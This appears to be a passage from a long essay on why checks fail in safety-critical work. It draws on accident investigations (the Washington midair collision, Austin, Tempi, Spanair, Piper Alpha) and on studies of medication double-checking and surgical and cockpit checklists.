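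It was also one of five aircraft coming in from the south in the dark. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, Jennifer Homendy's testimony to Congress, reproduces the investigators' analysis and puts the five aircraft about 3 to 20 miles from the helicopter. From there they would have been a tight cluster of lights near the horizon. Investigators who tried the same task from a nearby rooftop with night-vision goggles could see aircraft more than 16 miles away, but found it hard to tell which was nearest the bridge.

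The instructor pilot answered almost immediately. He never pointed the jet out to the pilot at the controls, although the crew had discussed other nearby hazards, such as cranes, earlier in the flight. The investigators concluded from this that he had not positively identified the jet and had probably mistaken another light for it. He died in the crash, so this is an inference, but it fits what he did later.

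Such replies had become routine. The FAA requires a crew to identify the other aircraft before asking for visual separation. But asking for it was widely known to be the quickest way through the airspace, and an army instructor told investigators that he sometimes replied before he had found traffic that was far away and not an immediate threat. Controllers took shortcuts too. In November 2024, inspectors at the tower heard a controller tell landing crews that helicopters had them in sight and were keeping clear, before the helicopter pilots had reported seeing them. If pilots say "in sight" whether or not they have found the right aircraft, the controller learns only that the radio works, as with the field operator's "yes" about valve 12.

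Another chance to check came 26 seconds before the collision, when a conflict alert went off in the tower. Six seconds later the controller asked the helicopter crew whether they had the jet in sight, and then told them to pass behind it. Someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone switch for 0.8 seconds and blocked the words "pass behind". The instructor pilot said again that he had an aircraft in sight and asked for visual separation, and the controller again approved it. By then the two aircraft were less than a mile apart.

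The controller's question had the same weakness as the first exchange, because a pilot watching the wrong aircraft could honestly answer yes. The instructor pilot seems to have believed the jet was in the usual stream landing on runway 1. Only 5% to 7% of northbound arrivals had used runway 33 in the previous year. The instructor told the pilot to "kinda come left", adding that he thought this was why the controller was asking. A left turn would have taken them away from the runway 1 traffic, but the jet was approaching from their left.

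If the controller had said "ten o'clock, one mile", the crew would have known where to look. FAA procedures already called for a safety alert with the other aircraft's position and, where feasible, an action to take. The investigators concluded that such an alert to either crew could have averted the collision. But giving one would have taken more thought than the question the controller asked, and one person was handling both helicopters and aeroplanes, with up to 12 aircraft on frequency. An alarm had been audible behind 18 of the controller's transmissions in the previous half-hour, so alarms had little urgency by then.

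The approval may even have reassured the jet's crew. They could hear the controller but not the helicopter, which was on a separate frequency. If they were listening, they heard the controller tell the helicopter to pass behind a jet and then approve visual separation, which would have suggested that the helicopter's crew had seen them. The jet's cockpit recording does not show whether they noticed these calls.

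The NTSB attributed the accident to more than the radio exchange. Its statement of probable cause begins with the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route so close to a runway approach, the agency's failure to act on warnings about the route, and the air traffic system's overreliance on visual separation. The helicopter was also above the route's 200-foot limit, probably because its altimeters read about 100 feet too low.

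### A landing crew that looked

Before dawn on 4 February 2023, in fog at Austin, Texas, a controller cleared a FedEx Boeing 767 to land and then cleared a Southwest Boeing 737 to take off from the same runway ahead of it. The FedEx crew heard the take-off clearance and asked the controller to confirm that they could still land, which the controller did. They continued down, saw the 737 ahead of them, and abandoned the landing. The aircraft came within about 200 feet of each other, but none of the 131 people on board was hurt.

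The FedEx crew checked twice, and only the second check helped. They first asked the controller, who still wrongly assumed that the 737 would be gone in time. They then looked at the runway, which gave them evidence that did not depend on that assumption.

The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* on Austin gives the controller's assumption as the probable cause. It lists the FAA's failure to require surface detection equipment at the airport among the contributing factors. It also criticises the Southwest crew for failing to allow for the aircraft about to land and for not telling the controller that they needed extra time on the runway before take-off. They too had accepted a clearance without comparing it with what they knew about the other traffic.

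Unlike either crew at Washington, the FedEx crew could hear both the conflicting clearance and the crew it was for. At Washington, a shared frequency would have let the helicopter crew hear the jet's pilots accept the approach to runway 33. The FedEx crew could also avoid the conflict safely without anyone's permission. Even so, they saw the 737 very late, and in slightly thicker fog they might not have seen it at all.

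### The route nobody checked at Tempi

At Tempi in northern Greece, there was far more time to discover the mistake. Passenger train IC-62 left Larissa for Thessaloniki at 23:05 on 28 February 2023, 48 minutes late and with 352 people on board, according to the official Greek investigation, EODASAAM's *Head-on collision between a passenger train and a freight train in Tempi* (2025). A freight train left Neoi Poroi, further north, at almost the same time, heading towards it. The two trains were on the same track and collided head-on shortly after 23:18, killing 57 people.

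The Larissa stationmaster could have set the passenger train's route automatically, which would have moved all the switches (movable rails that direct trains between tracks) to the right position. According to Railway Gazette's summary of the findings, he instead ordered manual operation and forgot to set one switch correctly. The investigators thought it highly unlikely that he did this on purpose. In extracts that Proto Thema (2025) published, they describe a control panel that could confuse an inexperienced person, with useful information scattered across it and no clear written instructions.

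The stationmaster then gave the driver permission to leave. In the recording Greek media released after the accident, he tells the driver to pass the red exit signal and continue to the entry signal at Neoi Poroi. The driver asks whether to go, and the stationmaster answers "go, go". Neither mentions the switches. EODASAAM considers this an incomplete communication procedure and says the stationmaster should have reacted to it.

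A complete read-back would not have shown which way the switches pointed. It might have helped indirectly, since a driver who has just said which track to expect has more reason to stop when the train is about to take the other one.

The investigators expected the drivers to check the route by stopping before the wrongly set switches, 118 A/B, and calling the stationmaster. They found no sign that the drivers reacted. The investigators' main explanation, also in Proto Thema, is that stationmasters often sent trains along the opposite track. This had already happened between Larissa and Neoi Poroi earlier that day, and the same drivers had used the opposite track on their way into Larissa. Being sent onto it again therefore looked like another ordinary diversion, though it would have been strong evidence of a mistake on a line where trains run there only in emergencies.

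In 2026, an Athens court found that working signalling, remote traffic control, automatic train protection and railway radio would have prevented the collision even after the stationmaster's error, according to Dnews' *Greek Court Ruling Holds State Responsible for Tempi Train Disaster*. The systems were either out of order or not fully installed. Politis' *Απόφαση-κόλαφος για τα Τέμπη* reports the judges' reasoning about the radio, which was that the passenger train's driver could have called the freight driver when he realised he was on the southbound track. This is the least convincing part of the ruling. Unlike automatic train protection, a better radio would have helped only if the driver had found the track alarming, and the investigators' explanation suggests that he had little reason to.

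The criminal trial is still under way. Skai.gr's *Σταθμάρχης Νέων Πόρων στη δίκη για τα Τέμπη* (2026) reported on 3 December that the stationmaster from Neoi Poroi told the court that automatic route setting would have prevented the mistake.

Drivers and neighbouring stationmasters can catch such errors. On Athens' suburban railway in 2024, a stationmaster allegedly gave an order that would have put two passenger trains on a head-on course. ABC News' *Greek stationmaster suspended after 2 trains were ordered onto a collision course* reports that the drivers and a stationmaster elsewhere quickly recognised the mistake and stopped one of the trains.

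### Looking takes less time than asking

Receivers can't question every clearance, because almost all clearances are sound and traffic would stop if every pilot and driver demanded proof. In the last two minutes before the Washington collision, the controller and the crews on frequency made 29 transmissions, about one every four seconds. If each clearance had led to another exchange, the controller would have had even less time to look for conflicts, and more messages would have blocked each other. Asking again also didn't help at Austin.

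But most of the checks in these cases needed a radio call only if something was wrong, and existing rules already covered many of them. American regulations require pilots to watch for other aircraft whenever the weather allows, even under air traffic control, and to ask for clarification if they are unsure about a clearance. FAA guidance tells flight crews to scan the whole runway and its approach before entering or crossing. The agency's *Aeronautical Information Manual* tells pilots to stop for red entrance lights even if they have a clearance, and then to contact the tower.

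Looking often takes no extra time because the receiver is waiting or moving anyway. At LaGuardia the convoy stood near the runway while it tried to contact the tower, and Truck 1 then took up to ten seconds to reach the hold line. Its crew could have looked towards the approach during either period without delaying the response. Waiting for the red lights to go out would have delayed them by only 14 seconds, and the jet would have passed before they reached the runway. At Tempi, stopping before the switches and calling the stationmaster might have taken a few minutes on a train that was already 48 minutes late.

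The objection is stronger where the receiver is unlikely to see the danger. Homendy cites modelling in which a pilot without an alert has less than an 85% chance of spotting another aircraft in daylight until 12 seconds before a collision, when the two are closing at 120 knots. At Washington it was dark and the aircraft were closing at about 200 knots. The NTSB has long argued that telling pilots to scan harder will not overcome these limits. Making the receiver responsible for a check does little good if the receiver can't do it reliably.

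Sometimes the receiver can't see the relevant fact. At Tampere in Finland on 20 September 2023, a traffic controller authorised a goods train to reverse onto a section of track, wrongly assuming that it would fit. According to *R2023-01 Collision of two goods trains in Tampere on 20 September 2023* (2024), a summary from the EU's railway agency (ERA), the train was too long, and its wagons ran past the signal at the end of the section and hit the side of another train. Nobody was hurt. The driver could not see the rear of the train and did not know that it had passed the signal. Someone had to compare the train's length with the track's before the train moved, and the natural person to do that was the controller authorising the move.

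## Second checkers who are not independent

People often guard against overlooked mistakes by having a second person check. Two radiologists read the same mammogram, and two nurses check the same syringe. If a nurse overlooks 10% of the errors in the drugs they prepare, and a colleague overlooks 10% of what is left, only 1% of the errors reach a patient. But this figure holds only if the colleague is as good at finding the errors the first nurse missed as at finding any others. On real wards this is often untrue. Researchers have studied the problem most closely in hospital medication.

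### Checking the drug or checking the answer

An *independent check* starts from the original evidence, without the first person's result. The second nurse reads the prescription, works out the dose from the child's weight, looks at the vial and the syringe, and only then compares results with the first nurse. In a *primed check*, the first nurse has already told the second what to expect. *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines* (Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson, 2026) quotes a hospital medication safety officer on the difference between asking "can you check this morphine?" and asking "what is this?", which nobody can answer without looking at the label.

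Suppose the first nurse misplaces a decimal point, draws up 5 mg of morphine instead of 0.5 mg, and says "five milligrams of morphine". The second nurse looks at the syringe, sees 5 mg, and agrees. This check only compared the syringe with the first nurse's words. They matched, just as a pilot's read-back matches when the controller has given the wrong heading. To find the error, the second nurse would have had to redo the calculation.

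Differences in rank can also make a second check less independent. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* that a junior nurse may hesitate to question a drug that a senior nurse has prepared. A junior nurse who does the calculation properly and gets a different answer may decide that the mistake is their own.

Checkers may also put in less effort because of *social loafing*, the tendency to work less hard on a shared task than alone. In experiments, people clapped more quietly and pulled a rope less hard when others joined in. According to *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), people loaf more when nobody can tell who contributed what, when their work duplicates a colleague's, and when the colleague is good at the task. Hiding the first nurse's result prevents priming but may not prevent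 loafing, since both nurses still know that somebody else is checking.

Cymek tested how much this matters with a task based on mammography. Volunteers searched blurred images for a rare letter E among decoy Fs. Some worked alone, while others believed they were the first or second inspector in a team and could not see their partner's findings. The team members searched as long and as thoroughly as the people working alone. Solo inspectors found 40% of the targets, so two working independently should have found about 64% between them. The teams found 71%, more than predicted, because each member found slightly more than the solo inspectors did, although that difference could be due to chance.

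In a second experiment, the second inspectors could see their partner's marks, and they spent significantly less time searching. They still found about as many targets as the first inspectors, and the teams again did better than people working alone. But Cymek describes an earlier simulation of quality control in a chemical plant, where people who saw the ratings of a highly reliable partner did much less checking themselves and found fewer defects. A good first checker may therefore be harder to back up than a mediocre one, because the second person soon learns that there is rarely anything left to find.

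Keeping checkers apart had a similar advantage in a simulated railway task. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025) had 198 people work in pairs for 32 minutes, looking for misrouted trains. Those who checked independently were more accurate than those who checked together. This result does not show that a second checker is worth having. In *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023) reviewed nine earlier studies from aviation, chemical manufacturing and psychology, and none found that two people detected errors better than one.

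### 5,140 doses in a Sydney children's hospital

Johanna Westbrook, who directs a health systems research centre at Macquarie University in Sydney, led two studies of double-checking medicines, one on hospital wards and one in a simulator. In *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (2026), she draws on both to argue that hospitals should stop requiring double-checks.

In the earlier study, published in 2021, observers followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. The observers noted what each nurse gave and how any second nurse checked it. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared the observers' notes with the patients' charts to find errors.

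Hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of the doses. The nurses did the following:

| Type of check | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete or none | 231 | 6.5% |

This happened even though the rules were clear. The policy barred nurses from sharing details before or during the check, and a flow chart set out each person's role. Many hospitals give less guidance. Of the 82 English hospital policies that Halligan and colleagues analysed, 63% called for independence, but only 26% explained how to do a double-check or why independence matters.

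The compulsory checks made no measurable difference. Nurses made 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 per 100 without one. These errors include any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, and one dose can involve several, so the figures don't mean that most children received the wrong drug. After adjustment for differences between patients, nurses and working conditions, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher, so the study can't rule out a moderate benefit. It also provides little evidence about independent checks, because it included only 36 and the analysis grouped them with the primed ones.

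For the other 1,577 doses, such as creams, vitamins and oral antibiotics, nurses could decide whether to ask for a second check. They asked for one on 416 doses, which had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 per 100 for the rest. The adjusted odds of an error were 29% lower (confidence interval 5% to 46%). Only seven of these checks were independent, so primed checks seemed to help when nurses chose them but not when policy required them.

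One plausible reason is that a nurse who chooses to ask for a check often has a real doubt. The colleague then has a question to answer, instead of one more syringe to approve in a long shift. Most of the gap came from wrong doses (17 per 100 against 29), the sort of error a nurse might suspect.

But the nurses who asked for these checks were more likely than the others to have under two years' experience, to be working after 6 pm, and to be doing one thing at a time. A quiet evening gives a nurse time both to find a colleague and to prepare the drug carefully. The researchers adjusted for the differences they had recorded, but they couldn't record how careful each nurse was already being, so the comparison may overstate the benefit of the checks. It may also understate the benefit, if nurses ask about the doses they are most likely to get wrong. An observational study can't separate these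 possibilities.

Each second check took the checking nurse an average of 6.4 minutes, not counting the search for someone free to do it. At one hospital giving 1,800 doses a day, this came to about 133 nurse-hours daily.

### Assigning nurses to check alone or in pairs

Earlier comparisons had left the question open. The classic one found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking, and the researchers who ran it doubted that such a small gap mattered clinically. The Sydney observers counted about 240 times as many errors per dose, so the older study must have used a much narrower count. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, one of several papers that recount the older study, also lists the drawbacks of double-checking, including extra workload and less clarity about who is responsible.

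Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, planted errors in a simulated patient's care and randomly assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses to check singly or together. The double-checking pairs found more errors but still missed many. The harder error to detect was a dose miscalculated for the patient's weight. Seven of the 21 double-checking pairs found it, compared with two of the 22 pairs in the single-check group. With so few pairs, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time. In some pairs, the second nurse made matters worse by rushing the first or by wrongly reassuring a nurse who had voiced a concern.

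Koyama and colleagues reviewed 13 studies in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) and rated three of them as good. One of these linked double-checking to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third only measured how often nurses followed the double-checking policy. Only three of the 13 studies reported whether and how they had separated independent checks from primed ones.

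In 2026 Westbrook's group published a simulation trial that enforced independence. It involved 82 nurses from two children's hospitals, working in 41 pairs for two hours each. Every pair gave some sets of medicines with single checks and others with independent double-checks, and the researchers randomised both the order and the sets. Across 1,160 doses, the nurses had 640 chances to detect a planted error:

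| Nurses | Detected with single checks | Detected with independent double-checks | Adjusted change in detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 11% higher |
| Under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | No significant change |
| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% | 26% higher |

Independent checking therefore works, at least in a simulator, but both people still missed more than a fifth of the errors. Checking also added about five minutes to each set of medicines. The benefit could well be smaller on a ward, where real errors are rarer and a colleague may be waiting to get back to a patient.

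The researchers measured loafing by comparing how well nurses did alone and as the first checker of a pair. Westbrook reports that nurses were 10% less likely to detect an error when working in pairs. Pairs can still do better overall, as they did here, because two nurses can find more errors together than one alone even if each finds fewer. The effect was strongest among early-career nurses, whose detection rate was 26% higher when they checked alone. They knew someone else would look afterwards and may have assumed this person was better at it.

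Splitting 82 nurses by experience leaves small groups, so the difference between them should be replicated before anyone bases policy on it. The early-career nurses' apparent fall from 73% to 67% could easily be chance. But there is no sign in the trial that a second check makes up for inexperience, which is one of the main reasons hospitals might want one.

### Putting a number on dependence

Engineers who estimate risks at nuclear power plants needed a way to account for checkers who are not independent. Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980; final edition 1983) set out five levels of dependence between tasks. Two tasks are dependent if failing at one changes the chance of failing at the other, whether or not the same person does both.

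Let N be the share of errors that each checker would miss when working alone. The formulas give the chance that the second checker misses an error that the first has already missed. Multiplying this by N gives the share that both miss. The table works this out for N = 0.1, as in the opening example, and for N = 0.337, the share that nurses in the 2026 trial missed with single checks:

| Dependence | Chance that the second misses what the first missed | Value if N = 0.1 | Both miss if N = 0.1 | Both miss if N = 0.337 |
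|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (independent) | N | 10% | 1.0% | 11.4% |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 14.5% | 1.5% | 12.5% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 22.9% | 2.3% | 14.5% |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 55% | 5.5% | 22.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% | 33.7% |

With N = 0.1, a second check with high dependence misses five and a half times as many errors as an independent one. It still catches 45% of the errors left by the first check, but anyone who assumed independence would expect it to catch 90%.

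The pairs in the trial missed 22.3% of the planted errors. The expected rate is 11.4% for independent checkers and, according to the handbook, 22.5% for highly dependent ones, so the nurses did about as well as highly dependent checkers would, even though they checked separately.

The close match is partly luck. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) shows that all five formulas have the form a + (1 − a)N, where a is the degree of dependence. The value of a is 0 for independence, 5% for low, 14.3% for moderate, 50% for high and 100% for complete dependence. Swain and Guttmann gave no documented basis for these values and recommended revising them as data came in, but engineers have used them unchanged for over four decades. The trial gives a = 49%, but any value from about 30% to 70% would fit, allowing only for the uncertainty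 in the pairs' result.

Yang and Park tried to measure *a* directly, using errors that student operators made while starting up a simulated reactor. Their eight worked examples range from 20% to 100%. Each rests on only one or two runs in which both actions failed. The examples leave out pairs of actions that never failed together, which pushes the estimates up. They also concern successive steps in a procedure, which may depend on each other for different reasons than two people's checks of one syringe.

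The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, advises analysts to expect dependence between an operator and a checker if the checker stands at the operator's shoulder, the two know and trust each other, and the check does not use a form. Analysts should then normally assume at least moderate dependence for a second checker and at least high dependence for a third or fourth, unless they can justify a lower level. The first two conditions also generally describe two nurses in a medication room, although their check does involve paperwork.

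### Errors that are hard for everyone

Applying the formulas to the trial assumes that each nurse in a pair would miss 33.7% of errors when working alone, that the pair missed an error only when both nurses did, and that every error is equally hard to find. The results could be very different if any of these assumptions is wrong.

The same calculation gives a = 17% for the experienced nurses, close to moderate dependence. Early-career nurses, however, missed 27% alone and 33% with double-checks. This is worse than complete dependence allows, because a second checker who adds nothing should still leave the first one's detections intact. Loafing could explain the result, because it makes each nurse perform worse than they would alone, but so could chance. Either way, the overall figure of 49% averages two groups that behaved differently.

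Loafing can also explain part of the overall shortfall. If both nurses in each pair were 10% less likely to find an error than when alone, but their checks were otherwise independent, they would together miss about 16%. That would explain a little under half of the gap between 11.4% and 22.3%.

The rest may have nothing to do with how the nurses influenced each other. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues studied what happens when programmers combine several techniques for finding software faults. They build on an earlier result that even programs written independently should not be expected to fail independently, because some problems are harder than others for everyone. The same reasoning applies to nurses. If 20% of the planted errors were invisible to all of them and each nurse missed 17% of the others, then single checkers would miss 33.7% overall and pairs would miss 22.3%, as they did in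 the trial, even without any priming, deference or loafing.

Some errors are harder to catch than others. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation exercise for hospital staff, 55% of participants noticed a documented allergy and 63% an expired drug, while 95% drew up the correct volume. But that much variation would add only two or three percentage points to what an independent pair misses. Differences in difficulty could explain the whole shortfall in the 2026 trial only if some errors were nearly impossible to find and most others were fairly easy. Detection rates for each planted error under single-checking would show what a truly independent pair should miss, and therefore how much of the shortfall comes from difficulty.

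The remedy depends on why the checkers are not independent. If the nurses are influencing each other, keeping them further apart should help. If they share a blind spot, adding a third nurse who has the same training and reads the same label won't help much, and the hospital needs a check that works differently, such as a barcode scan.

### Whether hospitals should keep the second check

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American patient-safety organisation, defended double-checks in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers*, its 2019 reply to Koyama and colleagues. ISMP agreed that the studies they reviewed were mostly poor, but pointed out that all seven that compared error rates had found fewer errors with double-checking. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because ISMP counted any result that leaned towards double-checking,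 even if it was too uncertain to distinguish from chance. Its better argument is that most of the studies did not test what it recommends. More than half looked at double-checks on every kind of medicine, and most did not establish whether the checks were independent.

ISMP recommends independent checks only for a few high-risk drugs, tasks or patients, not for every child or even every high-alert medicine (one especially likely to cause serious harm if something goes wrong). With fewer checks to do, nurses should have time to do them properly. ISMP also wants checkers to ask whether the drug makes sense for the patient's condition, which could catch a faulty prescription that two nurses would otherwise both follow.

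After the 2021 study, Westbrook advised pharmacists to keep following recommendations for independent double-checks until there was more evidence, according to Australian Pharmacist's *Double-checking does not always reduce medication errors*. But since the trial, her group has favoured strengthening single checks and letting nurses decide when they need a colleague to check. She cites an American children's intensive care unit that stopped requiring double-checks for high-risk drugs and saw no rise in errors or deaths over 40 months and 4,417 patients. That is reassuring, although deaths from drug errors are rare enough that a small increase would be hard to detect.

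Both sides reject a blanket rule. They disagree only about whether wards can do independent checks at all and who should choose the doses that get one. On feasibility, Westbrook can cite the 1% figure from Sydney and the nurses in the trial, who overwhelmingly said that independent checks were unworkable on a busy ward. ISMP can reply that nobody has time to check independently when nearly 70% of doses need a second nurse.

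Westbrook's studies show a drawback of letting nurses choose whether to ask for a check. In Sydney, nurses with under two years' experience were more likely to ask for one, but in the trial the experienced nurses were the ones who benefited. A nurse who has confidently misread a label also has no reason to ask. For a short list of drugs where one such mistake could kill, a compulsory check by an experienced nurse working from the prescription seems better supported than requiring checks for every drug or for none. No trial has yet tested this arrangement on a working ward.

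## Signatures and ticked boxes without the check behind them

Hospitals that require a second nurse to check a drug usually also require a second signature. The signature looks the same whether the nurse recalculated the dose or only glanced at the syringe. Westbrook's group learned how few of the Sydney checks were independent only because observers watched them being done.

Managers can't watch every check, so they ask for a record. Suppose a nurse has to tick a box on a form to confirm that a surgical patient has had an antibiotic, and the anaesthetist gives it on time in 98 of every 100 operations. A nurse who asks every time will tick 98 boxes and catch two omissions, while one who ticks every box without asking will tick 100, and nobody reading the forms can tell which two are false. If the hospital audits the forms, the nurse who never asks will get a perfect score, and a colleague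 who always asks but forgets a few ticks will be sent a reminder.

Experience does little to correct this, because most ticks made without a check turn out to be true, and most of the false ones do no visible harm. After a few hundred operations, a nurse can sincerely give the right answer from habit before thinking about the question.

### The surgical checklist in eight hospitals and in Ontario

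The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items in three groups. The operating team goes through one group before the anaesthetic (the sign-in), another just before the first cut (the time-out) and the last before the patient leaves the theatre (the sign-out). *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports that deaths fell by nearly half in a test of the checklist at eight hospitals, in cities as different as Seattle, Manila and Ifakara in Tanzania.

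Hospitals around the world adopted checklists on the strength of this result. In Ontario they did so under a provincial policy, which allowed Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, to compare the three months before each hospital's adoption with three months afterwards. They found almost no change:

| | Eight pilot hospitals | 101 Ontario hospitals |
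|---|---|---|
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | Over 100,000 in each period |
| Deaths | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after |
| Complications | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |

Chance can't explain the difference. An improvement in Ontario as large as the one in the pilot hospitals would have meant about 330 fewer deaths per 100,000 operations. The actual drop was about 60. The 95% confidence interval for the odds of death ran from 20% lower to 3% higher, which is consistent with a modest benefit but not with a halving of deaths.

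One explanation is that many Ontario teams filled in the form without doing the checks. Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, took this view in an editorial published with the study, and The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* makes the same argument. Urbach and colleagues knew when each hospital said it had adopted a checklist, but they had no observers in the operating theatres. They therefore measured the effect of a policy, which may be much smaller than the effect of actually doing all 19 checks.

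But incomplete use can't be the whole answer. Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* points out that the pilot hospitals improved even though their teams didn't complete every item either. Those hospitals had volunteered, and they introduced the checklist with local leaders and data collectors on hand, which may have changed how people worked together regardless of which items they ticked. Several were in poor countries and had more avoidable harm to remove. They also had no comparison group, so some of the improvement could have come from other changes or from staff knowing that someone was collecting data.

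The two studies also counted complications differently. Data collectors followed patients in the pilot hospitals, while the Ontario figures came from administrative records, which omit many minor complications. This matters less for deaths, which are hard to overlook in either kind of record. No single explanation for the different results is therefore convincing, and only a study that recorded both what teams did and what happened to their patients could show how much each explanation contributes.

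### What observers saw in operating theatres

AHRQ PSNet's *Implementing a surgical checklist* (2012) summarises a study in which Levy and colleagues observed 142 operations at an American children's hospital. The hospital's records showed that teams had completed the pre-incision part of the checklist in every operation, but the observers never saw a team complete all 13 items. On average, teams completed four. Levy and colleagues blamed the way the hospital had introduced the checklist rather than the individuals using it.

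The pattern is common beyond this one hospital. The systematic review *Compliance and Surgical Team Perceptions of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist* covers 13 studies of compliance. Teams started the checklist in more than 90% of operations, but how much of it they finished varied widely between studies. Completion was highest at the time-out and lowest at the sign-out, which teams completed less than half the time. By then the operation is over and people are probably turning to the next job.

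Most of these hospitals would score above 90% on a record that only shows whether a team "used the checklist". A team counted as using it may have covered the opening question but not the one that mattered to a particular patient.

### Answering "set" from habit

An airline checklist leaves less room for this, since one pilot reads each item aloud and the other has to look and reply. Dismukes and Berman (2010), in *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, examined how well it works on ordinary flights. Berman, himself an airline pilot, sat behind the crew on 60 flights at three airlines and noted every departure from the written procedures, however small. He counted 899, of which 194 involved checklists:

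| What the crew did | Times |
|---|---|
| Used the checklist in place of the set-up routine that should come before it | 48 |
| Answered without looking, before looking, or wrongly | 43 |
| Left out an item, or did it incompletely or incorrectly | 42 |
| Started the checklist at a bad moment | 31 |
| Recited the checklist from memory | 17 |
| Failed to call for the checklist | 13 |

Pilots at these airlines are supposed to set the controls in a practised order, called a flow, and then use the checklist to look again at the most critical ones. In the most common deviation, they skip the flow and set each control as they read the list. The checklist conversation still sounds complete, but the pilots look at the critical items once instead of twice and never look at the items that appear only in the flow.

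Dismukes and Berman suggest several reasons why a pilot might answer without looking. The pilot may have set the switch a minute earlier and see no point in looking again. Or the pilot may remember setting it on a previous flight, perhaps that morning, and mistake this for a memory of the current one. A pilot can also look at a switch in the wrong position and see it in the right one, because it has been right hundreds of times before. These explanations are plausible, but they come from general research on memory and attention, and Berman couldn't test them by watching from the back of a cockpit.

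The crews, or occasionally someone else such as a controller, corrected only 28 of the 194 checklist deviations. In a closer analysis of 31 flights, 89% of all deviations had no discernible effect beyond weakening a safeguard.

Dismukes and Berman stress that pilots probably deviated from procedure on well under 1% of the occasions when they could have. That rate is good for skilled work, but it includes thousands of checklist responses that would have been correct even without a check. A checklist is only needed on the rare flight when somebody has left a switch in the wrong position. Pilots may be less reliable than usual on those flights, because an interruption that makes a pilot forget the switch can also make the pilot hurry through the checklist.

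Some checklist items are also too vague to answer properly. In August 2005 a Helios Airways Boeing 737 left Cyprus with its pressurisation selector on manual, where maintenance staff had apparently left it. The crew missed this in their preflight routine and in two checklists, lost consciousness as the air thinned, and flew on under autopilot until the fuel ran out. All 121 people on board died. *Designing a Better Error Trap* (Berman and Dismukes, 2010) describes a captain who hears the challenge "Pressurization?", looks at the selector for landing altitude, and replies "Set". That reply also covers the panel's six switches and its other selector. Dismukes and Berman recommend splitting up such items and requiring a separate response for each control.

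### Flaps at Madrid

On 20 August 2008 a Spanair MD-82 took off from Madrid without its flaps and slats extended. These wing panels give a plane enough lift at low speed. The plane stalled immediately and crashed, killing 154 of the 172 people on board.

The crew of Spanair Flight 5022 had been ready to take off an hour earlier, but turned back because a temperature probe was overheating. After technicians dealt with it, the pilots prepared the aircraft again. The official Spanish report, CIAIAC's *Accident involving a McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82 (MD-82) aircraft, registration EC-HFP* (2011), lists the points at which they could have noticed that the flaps were not set. They did not move the flap lever during the After Start checklist, cross-check the lever or its indicator lights, or mention the flaps in the take-off briefing. The last opportunity was a visual check just before take-off. On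 the cockpit recording, the co-pilot repeats the correct flap and slat values without having checked them, according to the encyclopaedia article *Spanair Flight 5022*.

Checklist designers often ask for a number instead of "set" because a number is harder to say without looking. That did not help here because the crew already knew the planned value, so the co-pilot could give it from memory. Only the instruments could show that the real value was different.

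The aircraft also had a horn to warn of an incorrect take-off setting, but it did not sound, and CIAIAC could not establish why. The horn would also have been silent if the flaps had been properly set. CIAIAC also names poor crew coordination after unscheduled interruptions as a contributing factor.

Similar accidents had happened before. In *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations*, Dismukes and Berman (2008) reviewed 27 major American airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 that investigators attributed mainly to the crew. In five of them, the pilots forgot something critical and the checklist failed to catch it. Two of the American accidents, in 1987 and 1988, closely resembled the one at Madrid, including the failed warning.

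### Two permits for one pump

Unlike a cockpit checklist, which the same two people start and finish, usually within minutes, a permit to work may last for days. Everyone who signs it is relying on something that somebody else saw. An operator makes the equipment safe and issues the permit, and a foreman signs for it and explains the job to a crew. If they don't finish by the end of the shift, the foreman hands the permit back and the operator suspends it. The next shift then has to work out what state the equipment is in from the paperwork and a short conversation.

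This chain failed on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, on 6 July 1988. The day shift had taken a pump out of service for an overhaul under one permit. Contractors had removed the pump's pressure safety valve for testing under a second permit and put a metal blank over the open pipe. They could not refit the valve that evening, so the second permit was suspended overnight.

Many of the people involved died, but Lord Cullen's public inquiry pieced together the most likely sequence. Shortly before 22:00 the platform's other pump stopped and would not restart. The night shift knew that nobody had begun the overhaul of the first pump, so they believed they could safely restart it. They did not know that its safety valve was missing. When they started the pump, liquefied gas escaped around the blank and exploded. The disaster killed 167 people.

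The overhaul permit and the valve permit were both accurate, but neither referred to the other, and the platform kept suspended permits in the safety office instead of the control room. An operator who looked up the overhaul permit would have found nothing in it about the valve work. The operator needed to know about all the work done on the pump, and no single document recorded that.

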